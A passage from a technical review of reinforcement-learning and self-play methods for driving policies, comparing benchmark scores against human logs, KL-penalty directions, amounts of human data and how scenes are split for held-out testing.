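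A safe, smooth drive scores 0.97 if it covers 90% of the human's distance, but 0 if it covers only 15%, perhaps because the car waits for a larger gap. The official documentation, nuplan-devkit, also defines the distance from the human's path, but the software displays it without including it in the score.

### What it means to beat the human log

Xiaomi's main result is an average score of 93.57 over three sets of test scenes and two kinds of traffic. This is the score of the teacher with search, which receives exact positions, not of the camera-based planner. For comparison, Xiaomi also scored the human log, a replay of the human's recorded drive.

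| Test scenes | Human log, replayed traffic | DriveRL with search, replayed traffic | Human log, reacting traffic | DriveRL with search, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118) | 93.5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| Test14-hard (272) | 86.0 | 91.1 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random (261) | 94.0 | 95.9 | 75.9 | 95.1 |
| Average | 91.2 | 94.2 | 75.0 | 92.9 |

The comparison with reacting traffic is unfair to the human because the other vehicles no longer move as they did in the recording, while the human's car repeats its recorded path and can't respond to them. DriveRL leads by 10.5 points over all six settings, but by only 3.0 points with replayed traffic, where the human's decisions still fit the situation.

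The individual parts of the score show where that lead comes from. The human figures below are from Dauner and colleagues, and DriveRL's are from Xiaomi's test without search. Both sets are for Val14 with replayed traffic.

| Part of the score | Human log | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99 | 98.8 |
| Drivable area | 98 | 100.0 |
| Driving direction | 99 | 99.6 |
| Minimum progress | 100 | 98.9 |
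| Time to collision | 94 | 96.0 |
| Progress | 99 | 96.3 |
| Speed limit | 97 | 98.8 |
| Comfort | 99 | 98.8 |

DriveRL gained mainly by staying in the drivable area, keeping a longer time to collision and obeying the speed limit. It had no advantage in at-fault collisions. The human figure of 99 probably includes measurement errors too, because software labelled the road users' positions and the recorded cars are unlikely to have crashed in 1% of these short scenes. Dauner and colleagues note that the human drivers often exceed the speed limit. A planner that obeys the limit scores better on that part, though drivers behind it may expect it to go faster.

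A planner can score high without learning from people or from reward. PDM-Closed, which follows the lane centre and chooses among 15 rule-based options, scores 92.8 on Val14 with replayed traffic, less than a point below the human log. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Val14 consists mostly of basic driving situations. The planners differ more on the harder scenes of Test14-hard, where PDM-Closed scores 65.1 and DriveRL scores 90.0 without search.

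Reward training can also raise the score while making the ride rougher. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) tested Plan-R1, a planner that first imitates human driving and then trains on reward. On Val14 with replayed traffic, reward training raised its score from 85.5 to about 89 and helped it make more progress. Its first plan in each scene also became slightly more like the human's, but its peak jerk increased. The nuPlan score can hide such a change because comfort is a pass-or-fail test with a weight of only 2 out of 16.

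On NAVSIM, the version of the camera-based planner with additional simulated data scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human. It made more progress than the human (92.5 against 87.5) but did no better on any other part of the score. By contrast, the policy that beat the human on nuPlan made less progress than the human. Neither score measures whether other drivers could tell what the car was about to do.

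### Limits of human logs and of rewards

Xiaomi argues that human logs limit what a policy can learn. Each recording shows only one of several reasonable ways to handle a scene, the logs contain few dangerous deviations or recoveries, and a policy trained on them is open to covariate shift. Xiaomi's report also shows scenes where the human hesitates or stays stopped even though the road ahead is clear, while DriveZero drives on.

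These are good reasons to train beyond the logs, but a reward is also incomplete. A driver who hesitated may have been inattentive, or may have been letting someone else go first. Yielding like this is one of many conventions that people follow without being forced to, and training on a reward gives a policy no incentive to keep the conventions the reward omits.

Xiaomi measured this problem for an explicit rule, stopping at red lights. DriveRL's reward has no penalty for running them. In a smaller training setup, the policy ran red lights in 3.9% of the scenes in which the human had obeyed the signal. Adding a penalty reduced this to 2.0% but lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Stopping reduces progress and the benchmark doesn't reward obeying the signal, so choosing between the two policies by score would favor the one that runs more red lights.

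OPTED's teacher has no traffic-light term in its reward either, and its only inputs are the car's own motion, other road users and the road layout. Yet Da Col and colleagues show one example of VaVAM stopping correctly at a red light after fine-tuning. VaVAM may have kept this behaviour from its human pre-training, or the teacher may have stopped there because of other traffic. If pre-training is the reason, starting with a human-trained student has an advantage, but one example can't show how often fine-tuning preserves such behaviour.

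Unwritten conventions are harder to test, especially with simple simulated drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises the Intelligent Driver Model for its lack of variety and human-like decisions. Cars that follow this model, like other reactive traffic, can hide a policy's rude driving by braking for it. For use on real roads, Xiaomi trained DriveRL with copies of the policy driving some of the other cars, because neither replayed nor rule-based drivers respond as people do. The company has run this version on a small fleet and published a video, but it has not published collision or intervention rates.

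### The human influence that remains

Neither system is free of human driving data, although DriveZero uses much less of it as a direct target.

| Source of influence | OPTED | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| Driving pre-training | Student imitates human drivers; LTFv6 also imitates a planning program | None |
| Training scenes | Recorded | Recorded, with simulated scenes added in one version |
| Route or goals | The human's recorded path | Places the human later reached, often moved to a lane centre |
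| Other road users | Replayed | Replayed or rule-based |
| Reward | Progress, lane keeping, collisions, leaving the road | Goals, collisions, leaving the road and six measures of driving quality |

The goals are the least obvious of these influences. DriveRL gets a bonus for reaching a place that the human driver reached, so the recording still determines which turn to take and often which lane. The policy has to work out its own speed, timing and gaps, which other drivers rely on to predict what a car will do.

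## Self-play held near human driving by a small amount of data

DriveZero's teacher never copied a human path, and the version that Xiaomi put on real roads trained partly through self-play, driving among copies of itself. Unlike log replay, self-play provides traffic that reacts to the policy. It also needs no recorded actions. But the copies only have to coordinate with one another, so they may develop habits that people don't share.

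Some developers deal with this by adding a reward term for each human convention. Others keep a simple reward and penalise the policy for departing from a model of human drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, such a penalty, based on just half an hour of recorded driving, cut at-fault collisions with replayed traffic by two thirds, but the policy also left the road more often.

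### Why copies can agree with each other and clash with people

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a policy that beats strong copies of itself usually beats people too. Drivers have different destinations but all want to avoid colliding. They can often do this in several equally good ways, and which one works depends on what the other drivers do.

Suppose that two cars meet on a narrow road and each keeps to its own right or its own left. If they choose the same side they pass and earn 1, and otherwise they collide and earn −1. When a share p of all drivers keeps right,

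value of keeping right = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of keeping left = 1 − 2p.

At p = 0.55 the values are 0.1 and −0.1, so training raises p, which makes keeping right even more attractive, until everyone does it. At p = 0.45 everyone ends up on the left. Each population then drives perfectly among itself, so a test in self-play cannot reveal that a car from one would collide with every car from the other. At exactly p = 0.5 the two options have equal value, and a slight influence from human data decides which convention the population adopts. Real driving is far more complicated than this game, but the game suggests why a small amount of data might have a large effect.

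*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) also uses the side of the road as an example. It adds that copies of a policy can drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because each copy responds exactly as the others would.

### GIGAFLOW: writing the conventions into the reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, is the largest demonstration of self-play driving. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variants of eight artificial maps. A single policy with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight processors.

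The reward goes up for reaching goals and for staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It goes down for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration and jerk. Each road user has its own weights for these terms, drawn separately and given to the policy as an input. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy doesn't receive the weights of other road users, so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict. For a test, the developers choose weights that produce the driving style they want.

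The policy beat the best specialised systems of the time on benchmarks in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without having trained on any of them. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Among copies of itself, with the weights set for safety, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. That figure mostly measures how well the copies coordinate with each other, so it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

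*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* counts nine individually tuned terms in the reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic, along with several kinds of randomisation. It describes the approach as laborious and brittle.

An attempt to follow the same method gives this criticism some support. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to deploy them, with eight reward terms modelled on GIGAFLOW's. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted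 for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from their simulator.

The Tartu reward had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map doesn't distinguish them from signs to give way. The policy mostly stopped only when another car was coming. In 14% of 117 recorded violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The low scores may also be due to the networks, which were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on at most 630 years of driving. Still, the detour around the stop line shows that a policy can satisfy a rule that seemed complete to its developers without driving as they intended.

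### Human-regularised PPO, 2024

Cornelisse and Vinitsky replaced most of the reward terms with human data. Their policy's only reward is 1 for reaching its goal, and the simulator removes any car that collides or leaves the road. They cloned a reference policy from 200 recorded scenes, about 30 minutes of driving, and then trained a new policy by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the reference.

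On 10,000 held-out scenes, 8.9% of cars driven by the ordinary self-play policy collided when its copies controlled all the traffic, and 27.3% collided among replayed human drivers. With the penalty, the rates were 6.4% and 14.7%, which more than halved the difference between them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and concluded that the penalised policy kept larger gaps and drove more like the recorded drivers, which made those drivers' movements easier to anticipate.

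These collision rates are far too high for a useful driver. The simulator was slow, so training covered only 140 million steps and took five days. The experiment showed that the penalty helps but didn't vary the amount of human data.

### SPACeR: a large traffic model as the reference

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much better model of human driving as the reference: a version of SMART, the token-based traffic model, with supervised CAT-K training. The reference takes the whole scene as input, whereas each self-play agent receives only what lies within 50 m. The agents' reward includes the logarithm of the probability that the reference assigns to their chosen action, and a KL penalty keeps their action probabilities close to the reference's.

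The table gives the sim-agents realism score and minADE.

| Method | Realism score | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.710 | 12.7 |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 |

SPACeR drove more like people than the other two self-play methods did, but its paths were further from the recorded ones than the imitation models' paths were. Its network has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the reference model, and simulates nearly ten times as many scenes per second.

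Most of the improvement in realism came from the KL penalty. Realism was 0.69 with the goal reward and the log-probability reward but no KL penalty, slightly below ordinary self-play, and 0.73 with the goal reward and the KL penalty. The KL penalty also let Chang and colleagues drop the goal reward and keep only the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, which raised realism to 0.74. Used alone, the log-probability reward favours the action with the highest probability under the reference, and the agents' behaviour became less varied.

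The quality of the reference mattered surprisingly little. Self-play with a reference that had 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. The reward trains the policy not to crash, so the reference only has to indicate which safe ways of driving look human.

Chang and colleagues also used their traffic to rank 38 planners. Their rankings agreed less with log replay than rankings from CAT-K traffic did, and they interpret this as evidence that their traffic reacts more. Peng and colleagues had treated closer agreement with log replay as a sign of better traffic. Neither team could check its interpretation against real drivers.

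### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse, Vinitsky and five others returned to the question with a simulator that runs about 390,000 steps a second, compared with 2,000 in 2024. They call their two-stage method spiced self-play, after the pinch of spice that changes a whole dish.

1. The team clones an anchor from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving and freezes it. The data come from nine-second scenes in Waymo's public dataset, and only from the car that made the recording, which a trained human driver was controlling.
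2. A new policy starts from random parameters and drives every road user in the scene. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The second stage minimises

PPO loss + λ × average over situations the new policy visits of KL(τ ‖ π),

where τ is the anchor, π is the new policy and λ is 0.075. Training lasts for 20 billion steps, the equivalent of 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

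Trained on 30 minutes of data, the anchor completes only 37% of test scenes with replayed traffic without colliding or leaving the road. But it never controls the car, and the new policy doesn't start from its parameters.

### What the direction of the KL penalty changes

The divergence is not symmetrical. Spiced self-play and human-regularised PPO use KL(anchor ‖ policy), which averages over the actions that the anchor would take:

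KL(τ ‖ π) = sum over actions of τ(a) × log[τ(a) / π(a)].

The policy therefore incurs a large penalty if it drops an action that people often take. Like most of the fine-tuning methods in earlier sections, SPACeR uses KL(policy ‖ anchor). This averages over the new policy's actions, so the penalty is large when the policy adopts an action that people rarely take.

In an invented example, a car reaches a narrow gap. The anchor waits 60% of the time, drives through 39% of the time and drives onto the verge 1% of the time.

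| New policy (wait, drive through, mount verge) | KL(anchor ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ anchor) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never drives through (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Often mounts the verge (0.42, 0.27, 0.31) | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The direction of the penalty in spiced self-play makes it over three times as large for giving up a human habit as for acquiring a strange one. The method therefore relies heavily on the reward to discourage strange manoeuvres, which works here because mounting the verge counts as leaving the road. A strange but harmless habit would be discouraged less.

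The two directions also respond differently to large rewards. For a single decision, the best policy under KL(anchor ‖ policy) is

π(a) = λ × τ(a) / (μ − r(a)),

where r(a) is the reward and μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the other direction, the exponential formula from the first section applies. Take the car waiting to turn across traffic, whose reference policy waits with probability 0.70, creeps forward with 0.25 and threads the gap with 0.05. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 5 and the penalty's weight is 0.2, the exponential formula reduces the probability of waiting to about one in five billion. Under KL(anchor ‖ policy) it is still 2.8%. The car is hardly polite in either case, but a policy that sometimes waits keeps collecting experience of waiting, and training can strengthen the habit if it proves useful.

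Minimising KL(τ ‖ π) is also a form of behaviour cloning. Because the anchor's probabilities are fixed, it is the same as maximising the average of log π(a) over actions drawn from the anchor, which is the cloning objective with the anchor in place of the human driver. Unlike the cloning term in BC-SAC, it applies in situations that the policy reaches by itself, as DAgger's labels do. But an anchor trained on 30 minutes of driving may predict poor actions in a situation unlike anything in its data.

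### Results against replayed drivers

The team tested each policy in log replay on 10,000 held-out scenes.

| Human driving data | Any collision | At-fault collision | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 0.6% ± 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 1.4% ± 0.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 1.2% ± 0.3 |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% ± 0.3 | 1.1% ± 0.3 |
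| SMART with CAT-K, 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data lowered the at-fault rate from 2.1% to 0.7%, a drop well beyond the stated margins. More data made no clear difference to this rate.

The same 30 minutes of human data more than doubled the rate of leaving the road. The combined rate of all collisions and off-road events was 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with 30 minutes. The paper's overall success score also barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.968, and reached 0.976 with 30 hours. So a small amount of human data mainly changed the kind of failure. The drop in at-fault collisions is worth the extra off-road events if those are minor, but the paper doesn't report how serious they were.

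Some of these events may be measurement artifacts. When the team replayed the human drives, 0.8% counted as leaving the road, and 1.2% did after the actions were rounded to the simulator's fixed steps. So even a policy that copied people perfectly would have a rate of about 1%. Errors in the anchor could also contribute. In the 2024 experiment, Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a stronger penalty led to more off-road events because the policy copied some of the reference's mistakes.

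Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes. The penalised policy drives more slowly, and replayed cars don't brake for it. It also spends longer in traffic, because the simulator removes a car once it reaches its goal. The average drive lasts 6.4 seconds with the penalty and 3.8 seconds without it. Per second of driving, the at-fault rate fell by roughly four fifths, while the rate of other collisions rose by only about a quarter.

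The 30 minutes covers only the human actions that the anchor copied. The maps, starting positions and goals for self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate fell from 14% when self-play used ten scenes to 0.7% when it used 50,000. Maps and starting positions are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but a developer with only half an hour of recordings couldn't reproduce the result. The 30 minutes also consists of 200 short excerpts from different scenes, which probably contain more variety than one half-hour drive.

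### How the penalty changes the driving

The clearest change is in speed. Without human data, the policy rushes to its goal because a discount of 0.99 per step makes arriving earlier more valuable. Each goal is the last position the human reached in the recording. Reaching it is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds.

| Average distance from the human (m) | No human data | With penalty |
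|---|---|---|
| Along the direction of travel | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| Sideways | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Overall, at matching moments | 14.1 | 5.9 |

The penalty more than halved the distance along the direction of travel, which mostly reflects timing. In the team's videos, the penalised policy also leaves larger gaps, yields at junctions and cuts in less. But it still reaches the goal position early, after 6.4 seconds on average. The human reached it only at the end of a nine-second recording, unless the car had already stopped there.

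Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data and didn't improve with more. All nine features of the realism score improved, whereas Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning had improved only the accident features. The policy without human data scored particularly badly on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, as expected of a driver that rushes.

The paper also reports less severe collisions, measured by the sudden change in the car's speed on impact. With human data, the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s, and the share of collisions above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. These figures need some caution because they are not all consistent. The paper states that, without human data, 23.3% of collisions exceeded 15 mph, 61.6% exceeded 5 mph and 94.2% exceeded 1 mph. Those shares imply an average of at least 2.5 m/s, but the reported average is 2.10.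 Slower driving should make collisions milder, so the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Is half an hour better than 52 days?

In the paper, SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset, 52 days of driving, had more than twice the at-fault rate of the self-play policy with 30 minutes of data. Imitation alone needs far more data. SMART's at-fault rate was 12.5% with 30 minutes of training data and 3.3% with 30 hours.

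But the self-play policies receive the position that the human eventually reached, while SMART, as Chang and colleagues describe it, predicts movement from the road layout and past motion, without a destination. SMART may reasonably turn left where the human went straight, and then meet replayed cars that do not react to it. The missing destination also makes it unfair to compare how much of the recorded route each system completed.

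SMART also drives more realistically, and its disadvantage in collisions disappears in difficult traffic. The team selected the 200 test scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each policy ten times in each scene. SMART's at-fault collision rate was 2.7%, compared with 2.6% for the spiced policy with 30 minutes of data and 2.8% for the one with 3 hours. The spiced policies still scored much higher on overall success, which requires reaching the goal (0.93 against 0.43).

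When SMART controlled every road user, more than half of them left the road, and the paper doesn't explain why. The rate barely changed with more training data, from 55.8% with 10 minutes to 53.5% with 52 days. When the fully trained model drove a single car, it left the road in only 1.1% of scenes. This pattern would fit a difference in how the test counted some road users, such as cars in car parks or people on pavements, better than it would fit bad driving. Until someone explains the high rate, it shouldn't count as evidence against imitation.

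### Compatible with recordings or with people?

The team wanted a policy that blends in with human drivers, but their main test measures only whether it can avoid traffic replayed from recordings. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic had an at-fault rate of only 0.2–0.3% in this test, lower than any spiced policy. But they did worse, at 0.8–1.2%, when copies of the policy controlled all the cars. A low rate in replay can therefore come from practice with traffic that never reacts, and doesn't by itself show that a policy has learned human conventions.

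The team also tried reactive traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, again in the 200 difficult scenes.

| Human driving data | At-fault, replayed traffic | At-fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The stated margins are 0.3 to 0.5 points. Human data clearly helped in replay, where the other traffic can't respond. In reactive traffic the benefit was smaller and less regular, and with 3 hours of data it was too small to distinguish from chance. The strongest evidence for the claim of compatibility therefore comes from replay. The weaker result in reactive traffic doesn't refute the claim, because the simulated drivers there follow a simple formula and don't share human conventions either.

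No live drivers took part. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky wrote that only real-world driving can truly establish compatibility, and suggested tests with people in virtual reality as an intermediate step. Such tests could measure how often people hesitate or brake for the policy, and whether they can predict what it will do next. The 2026 paper still lists transfer to real roads as an open question.

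The policy also couldn't learn some driving conventions because its inputs include other road users, lanes and road edges, but no traffic lights. It can stop at a red light only by reacting to other cars. Half an hour of human driving can't teach it to respond to the light itself, because the anchor doesn't receive traffic lights either.

*TerraZero* (2026), which describes another system for self-play without demonstrations, raises the opposite concern, that human-regularised PPO ties the policy to logged driving when self-play could explore beyond it. With 30 minutes of data, the spiced policies completed about 97% of scenes, compared with 37% for their anchors, so a weak penalty leaves plenty of room to improve. The objection is stronger where human habits are unsafe or inefficient, since the penalty protects those habits along with the useful ones.

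### Does imitation have to come first?

In the usual two-stage approach, imitation gives reinforcement learning a competent starting policy and often supplies the reference that limits drift. Spiced self-play uses imitation only as the reference, and the results suggest that this takes much less data than training a competent starting policy. The cloned policy failed in most scenes, so it would have been a bad starting point, but it was good enough as a guide to which safe behaviour looks human.

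Learning to drive mainly from reward takes an enormous amount of experience, and Peng and colleagues' traffic model learned little from reward alone. Spiced self-play could start from random driving because its simulator handles only positions and maps and renders no images. At the pace of AXE's camera-based training, 20 billion steps would take about 80 years. Pre-training by imitation therefore remains the practical choice for policies that learn from rendered images.

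A policy trained by self-play could instead become the teacher of a camera-based student, as in OPTED. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play results were limited to policies that receive processed positions and maps. It combines self-play with a form of DAgger, because DAgger needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning, and uses a fast simulator that draws simple views from the driver's perspective. If the teacher had learned with a human anchor, the student might inherit some of its conventions without copying large amounts of human driving.

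Even where simulation takes little compute, the experiment doesn't show that starting from scratch is better, because it didn't include a policy that started from the cloned anchor and trained with the same reward, penalty and number of steps. That comparison would show whether starting from human driving saves time or keeps the policy from finding better ways to drive.

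## What tests on held-out scenes show and what they miss

The evidence for spiced self-play comes mainly from 10,000 scenes that the policy never drove in training, and most of the other results so far come from similar tests. A policy that had only memorised its training scenes would do badly in such a test, so a good score is evidence that the policy learned something more general. How strong that evidence is depends on how the developers divided their recordings between training and testing, and on how many scenes they tested. A test that uses the same score as training can miss a fault in the reward.

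### Four choices about scenes

A reward stage complicates the usual division into training, validation and test scenes. Developers have to choose:

- whether the reward stage uses the same scenes as the imitation stage
- which scenes to use when comparing checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training) and settings such as the weight of the KL penalty
- which scenes to use for the final test
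- whether the final test covers other places or dates than the training.

The table shows how six experiments divided their scenes. In the last, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues used a system called NOMAD to adapt a policy to a city where it had no human driving to copy (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

| System | Imitation | Reward training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
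| BC-SAC | 6.4 million segments, or a difficult subset | Same segments | 10,000 segments, plus sets of 1,200, 19,000 and 66,000 difficult ones |
| Traffic model of Peng and colleagues | Waymo's public motion dataset | Same dataset | Sim-agents challenge |
| RAD | 2,000 hours of driving | Risky clips from the recorded demonstrations | 337 scenes |
| AXE | About 2,000 clips of rebuilt scenes and 1,400 others | 1,761 scenes, and apparently the 441 validation scenes too | Private competition scenes |
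| Spiced self-play | 200 excerpts (30 minutes) for the anchor | Up to 50,000 scenes | 10,000 scenes |
| NOMAD | 3,200 scenes from one city | 25,600 generated scenes on another city's roads | 800 scenes from the second city |

BC-SAC's full training set has 6.4 million segments, but the policies in its main comparison were trained on 400,000 segments, the hardest 10% of a separate collection.

Using the same scenes for imitation and reward training may make reward training less useful. Suppose an imitation policy fails in 2% of its training scenes and 5% of new ones. If reward training reuses the old scenes, it starts with fewer failures to learn from. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference that performs better in those scenes than elsewhere. Separate scenes would show where the policy fails outside its imitation data, but with a fixed supply of recordings, fewer would be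 left for imitation.

A direct test would train one policy on the same scenes in imitation and reinforcement learning, train another on different scenes in each stage, keep the total number of scenes equal, and compare the two policies on a third set. None of the experiments described so far does this. NOMAD comes closest, since it imitates drivers in Boston and then trains with a reward on Singapore's roads. It did almost as well as a policy that used 3,200 Singapore recordings in both stages. But that policy also copied local drivers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing scenes.

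Each choice based on the evaluation clips also makes them a less independent test, even if the policy never trains on them. Lim and colleagues made two such choices, both sensible ways to improve a policy. They looked at the clips on which early versions of AXE failed, then searched 9,924 others for similar ones to add to the training data. They also used validation data to set the thresholds for the filter that rejects unsafe paths.

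Private test scenes protect against tuning to the public ones, because developers can't examine how their policies fail on them. OPTED improved LTFv6 less than half as much on the competition's private scenes as on the public held-out ones. Tuning to the public scenes could explain part of that gap, as could differences between the two sets of roads.

### New scenes on familiar roads

Scenes can leak between the training and test sets when developers cut long recordings into short pieces. Ten seconds of waiting behind a bus look much like the next ten, so if one piece is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a policy can do well on the test by memorizing the scene.

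Lu and colleagues prevented this for BC-SAC by keeping everything that one vehicle recorded on one day in the same partition. This was probably important because their segments seem to overlap. Without overlap, 6.4 million ten-second segments would last 17,800 hours, and covering 100,000 miles in that time would mean an average speed below 6 mph, which is very slow even for city traffic. The paper gives the distance as "over 100k miles", so a higher total could explain some of the discrepancy.

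This rule doesn't keep training and test locations separate. All the driving was in San Francisco, so a test scene may show a street that also appears in the training data, recorded on another day or by another vehicle. The main policies were trained on difficult scenes, which come from a different period than the full set, so their results on the full test set also show how well they handled another period.

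Combining datasets can create overlap too. Lim and colleagues took AXE's training data from two NVIDIA collections and had to remove clips from one that duplicated drives in the other. A developer who trained on one collection and tested on the other without checking for duplicates would have counted those drives as unseen.

A random split can produce test scenes that closely resemble the training scenes. In NOMAD, Wang and colleagues randomly divided recordings from a single Singapore district into 3,200 training scenes and 800 test scenes, so both sets share the same road network. They trained a classifier to tell the sets apart using nine features of the traffic at the start of each scene, such as the number of vehicles, their speeds and their spacing. It scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

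A random split tests a policy on new moments in familiar traffic. This is a reasonable test for a fleet that will stay on the same streets, but it is weak evidence of how the policy will drive on streets outside its training data. Developers could check how much familiarity helps by reporting results separately for test scenes near the training roads and far from them.

### How many training scenes a policy needs

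The more scenes a policy trains on, the harder they are to memorise. Earlier researchers applied this idea to artificial roads. The simulator MetaDrive (2022), for example, generates varied road layouts to help reinforcement learning generalise.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on recorded scenes in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They trained policies by self-play, without imitation, on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 scenes from Waymo's public data and tested them on 10,000 others. With 10,000 or more training scenes, they found no significant gap between training and test results. The table gives the average share of road users per scene.

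| Outcome | Training scenes | Held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |

Collisions were 0.06 percentage points more common in the held-out scenes. The reported spread between scenes implies a standard error of about 0.04 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and it is very small even if it is real.

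The figure of 10,000 is not a general threshold, though. The policy had only about 50,000 parameters, which gives it little capacity to memorise thousands of scenes. AXE's imitation policy is almost a thousand times larger and works from images, which contain many more details it could memorise. In self-play, the traffic in each scene also changes as the policy improves, so the same scene gives varied practice. Even so, spiced self-play needed tens of thousands of scenes to reach its low at-fault collision rate.

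The averages are low, but in 896 of the 10,000 test scenes, at least one road user collided, left the road or missed its goal. Many road users also had an easy task because they started right next to their goals. When Cornelisse and colleagues excluded these road users from the training scenes, the off-road rate rose from 0.26% to 0.6%.

Some of the worst results came from unusual road layouts. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates, and the policy also had difficulty with tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks. A larger random training sample contains more roundabouts, but they remain a small share of it. A policy can therefore perform as well on test scenes as on training scenes, on average, and still drive badly in a layout that is rare in both.

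Cornelisse and colleagues also tested a manoeuvre that was almost absent from the recordings. They took 13 scenes from the test set, with 27 vehicles, and moved each goal behind its vehicle, so that the vehicle had to turn around. The share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. After 15 minutes of further training on these scenes, it returned to 100%.

However, this last figure is a training result, because the team fine-tuned the policy on the same 13 scenes. It shows that the policy can learn the manoeuvre quickly, but not that the policy can turn around in other scenes. Even if the 13 scenes had been new to the policy, 27 successes out of 27 would have been compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. A stronger test would use other scenes with goals behind the vehicles, and ordinary scenes to check that the extra training hadn't made normal driving worse.

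### NOMAD: a new city

Testing a policy in another city exposes it to unfamiliar roads and traffic. Wang and colleagues trained a policy by behavior cloning on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston, then tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of cases in Singapore, compared with 56% in Boston.

NOMAD then trained this policy by self-play on Singapore's roads. A program created new scenes by placing vehicles and goals on the map. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. As in spiced self-play, a KL(anchor ‖ policy) penalty kept the policy close to its imitation-trained reference, here the Boston policy. Training took a billion steps and 72 processor-hours.

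The policy did not imitate Singapore drivers, but NOMAD used some information from recordings of them. The available maps had no speed limits, so Wang and colleagues estimated them from recorded vehicle speeds. They also estimated traffic density from the 3,200 training recordings. A developer could get both the speed limits and the traffic density from other sources, and moderate errors in the density estimate made almost no difference to the results.

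| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, selected checkpoints | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play on reward alone | About 99% | About 0.65–0.70 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded to the simulator's steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The success rate includes cars that hit another vehicle and still reach their goals. A car succeeds if it comes within 2 m of its goal in nine seconds, and the simulator lets it continue after a collision.

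Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failed drives in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% of all drives to 0.9%, and those with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Driving on the other side of the road explains only a small part of the Boston policy's original trouble in Singapore. When the team mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, the policy's success rate rose by less than two percentage points.

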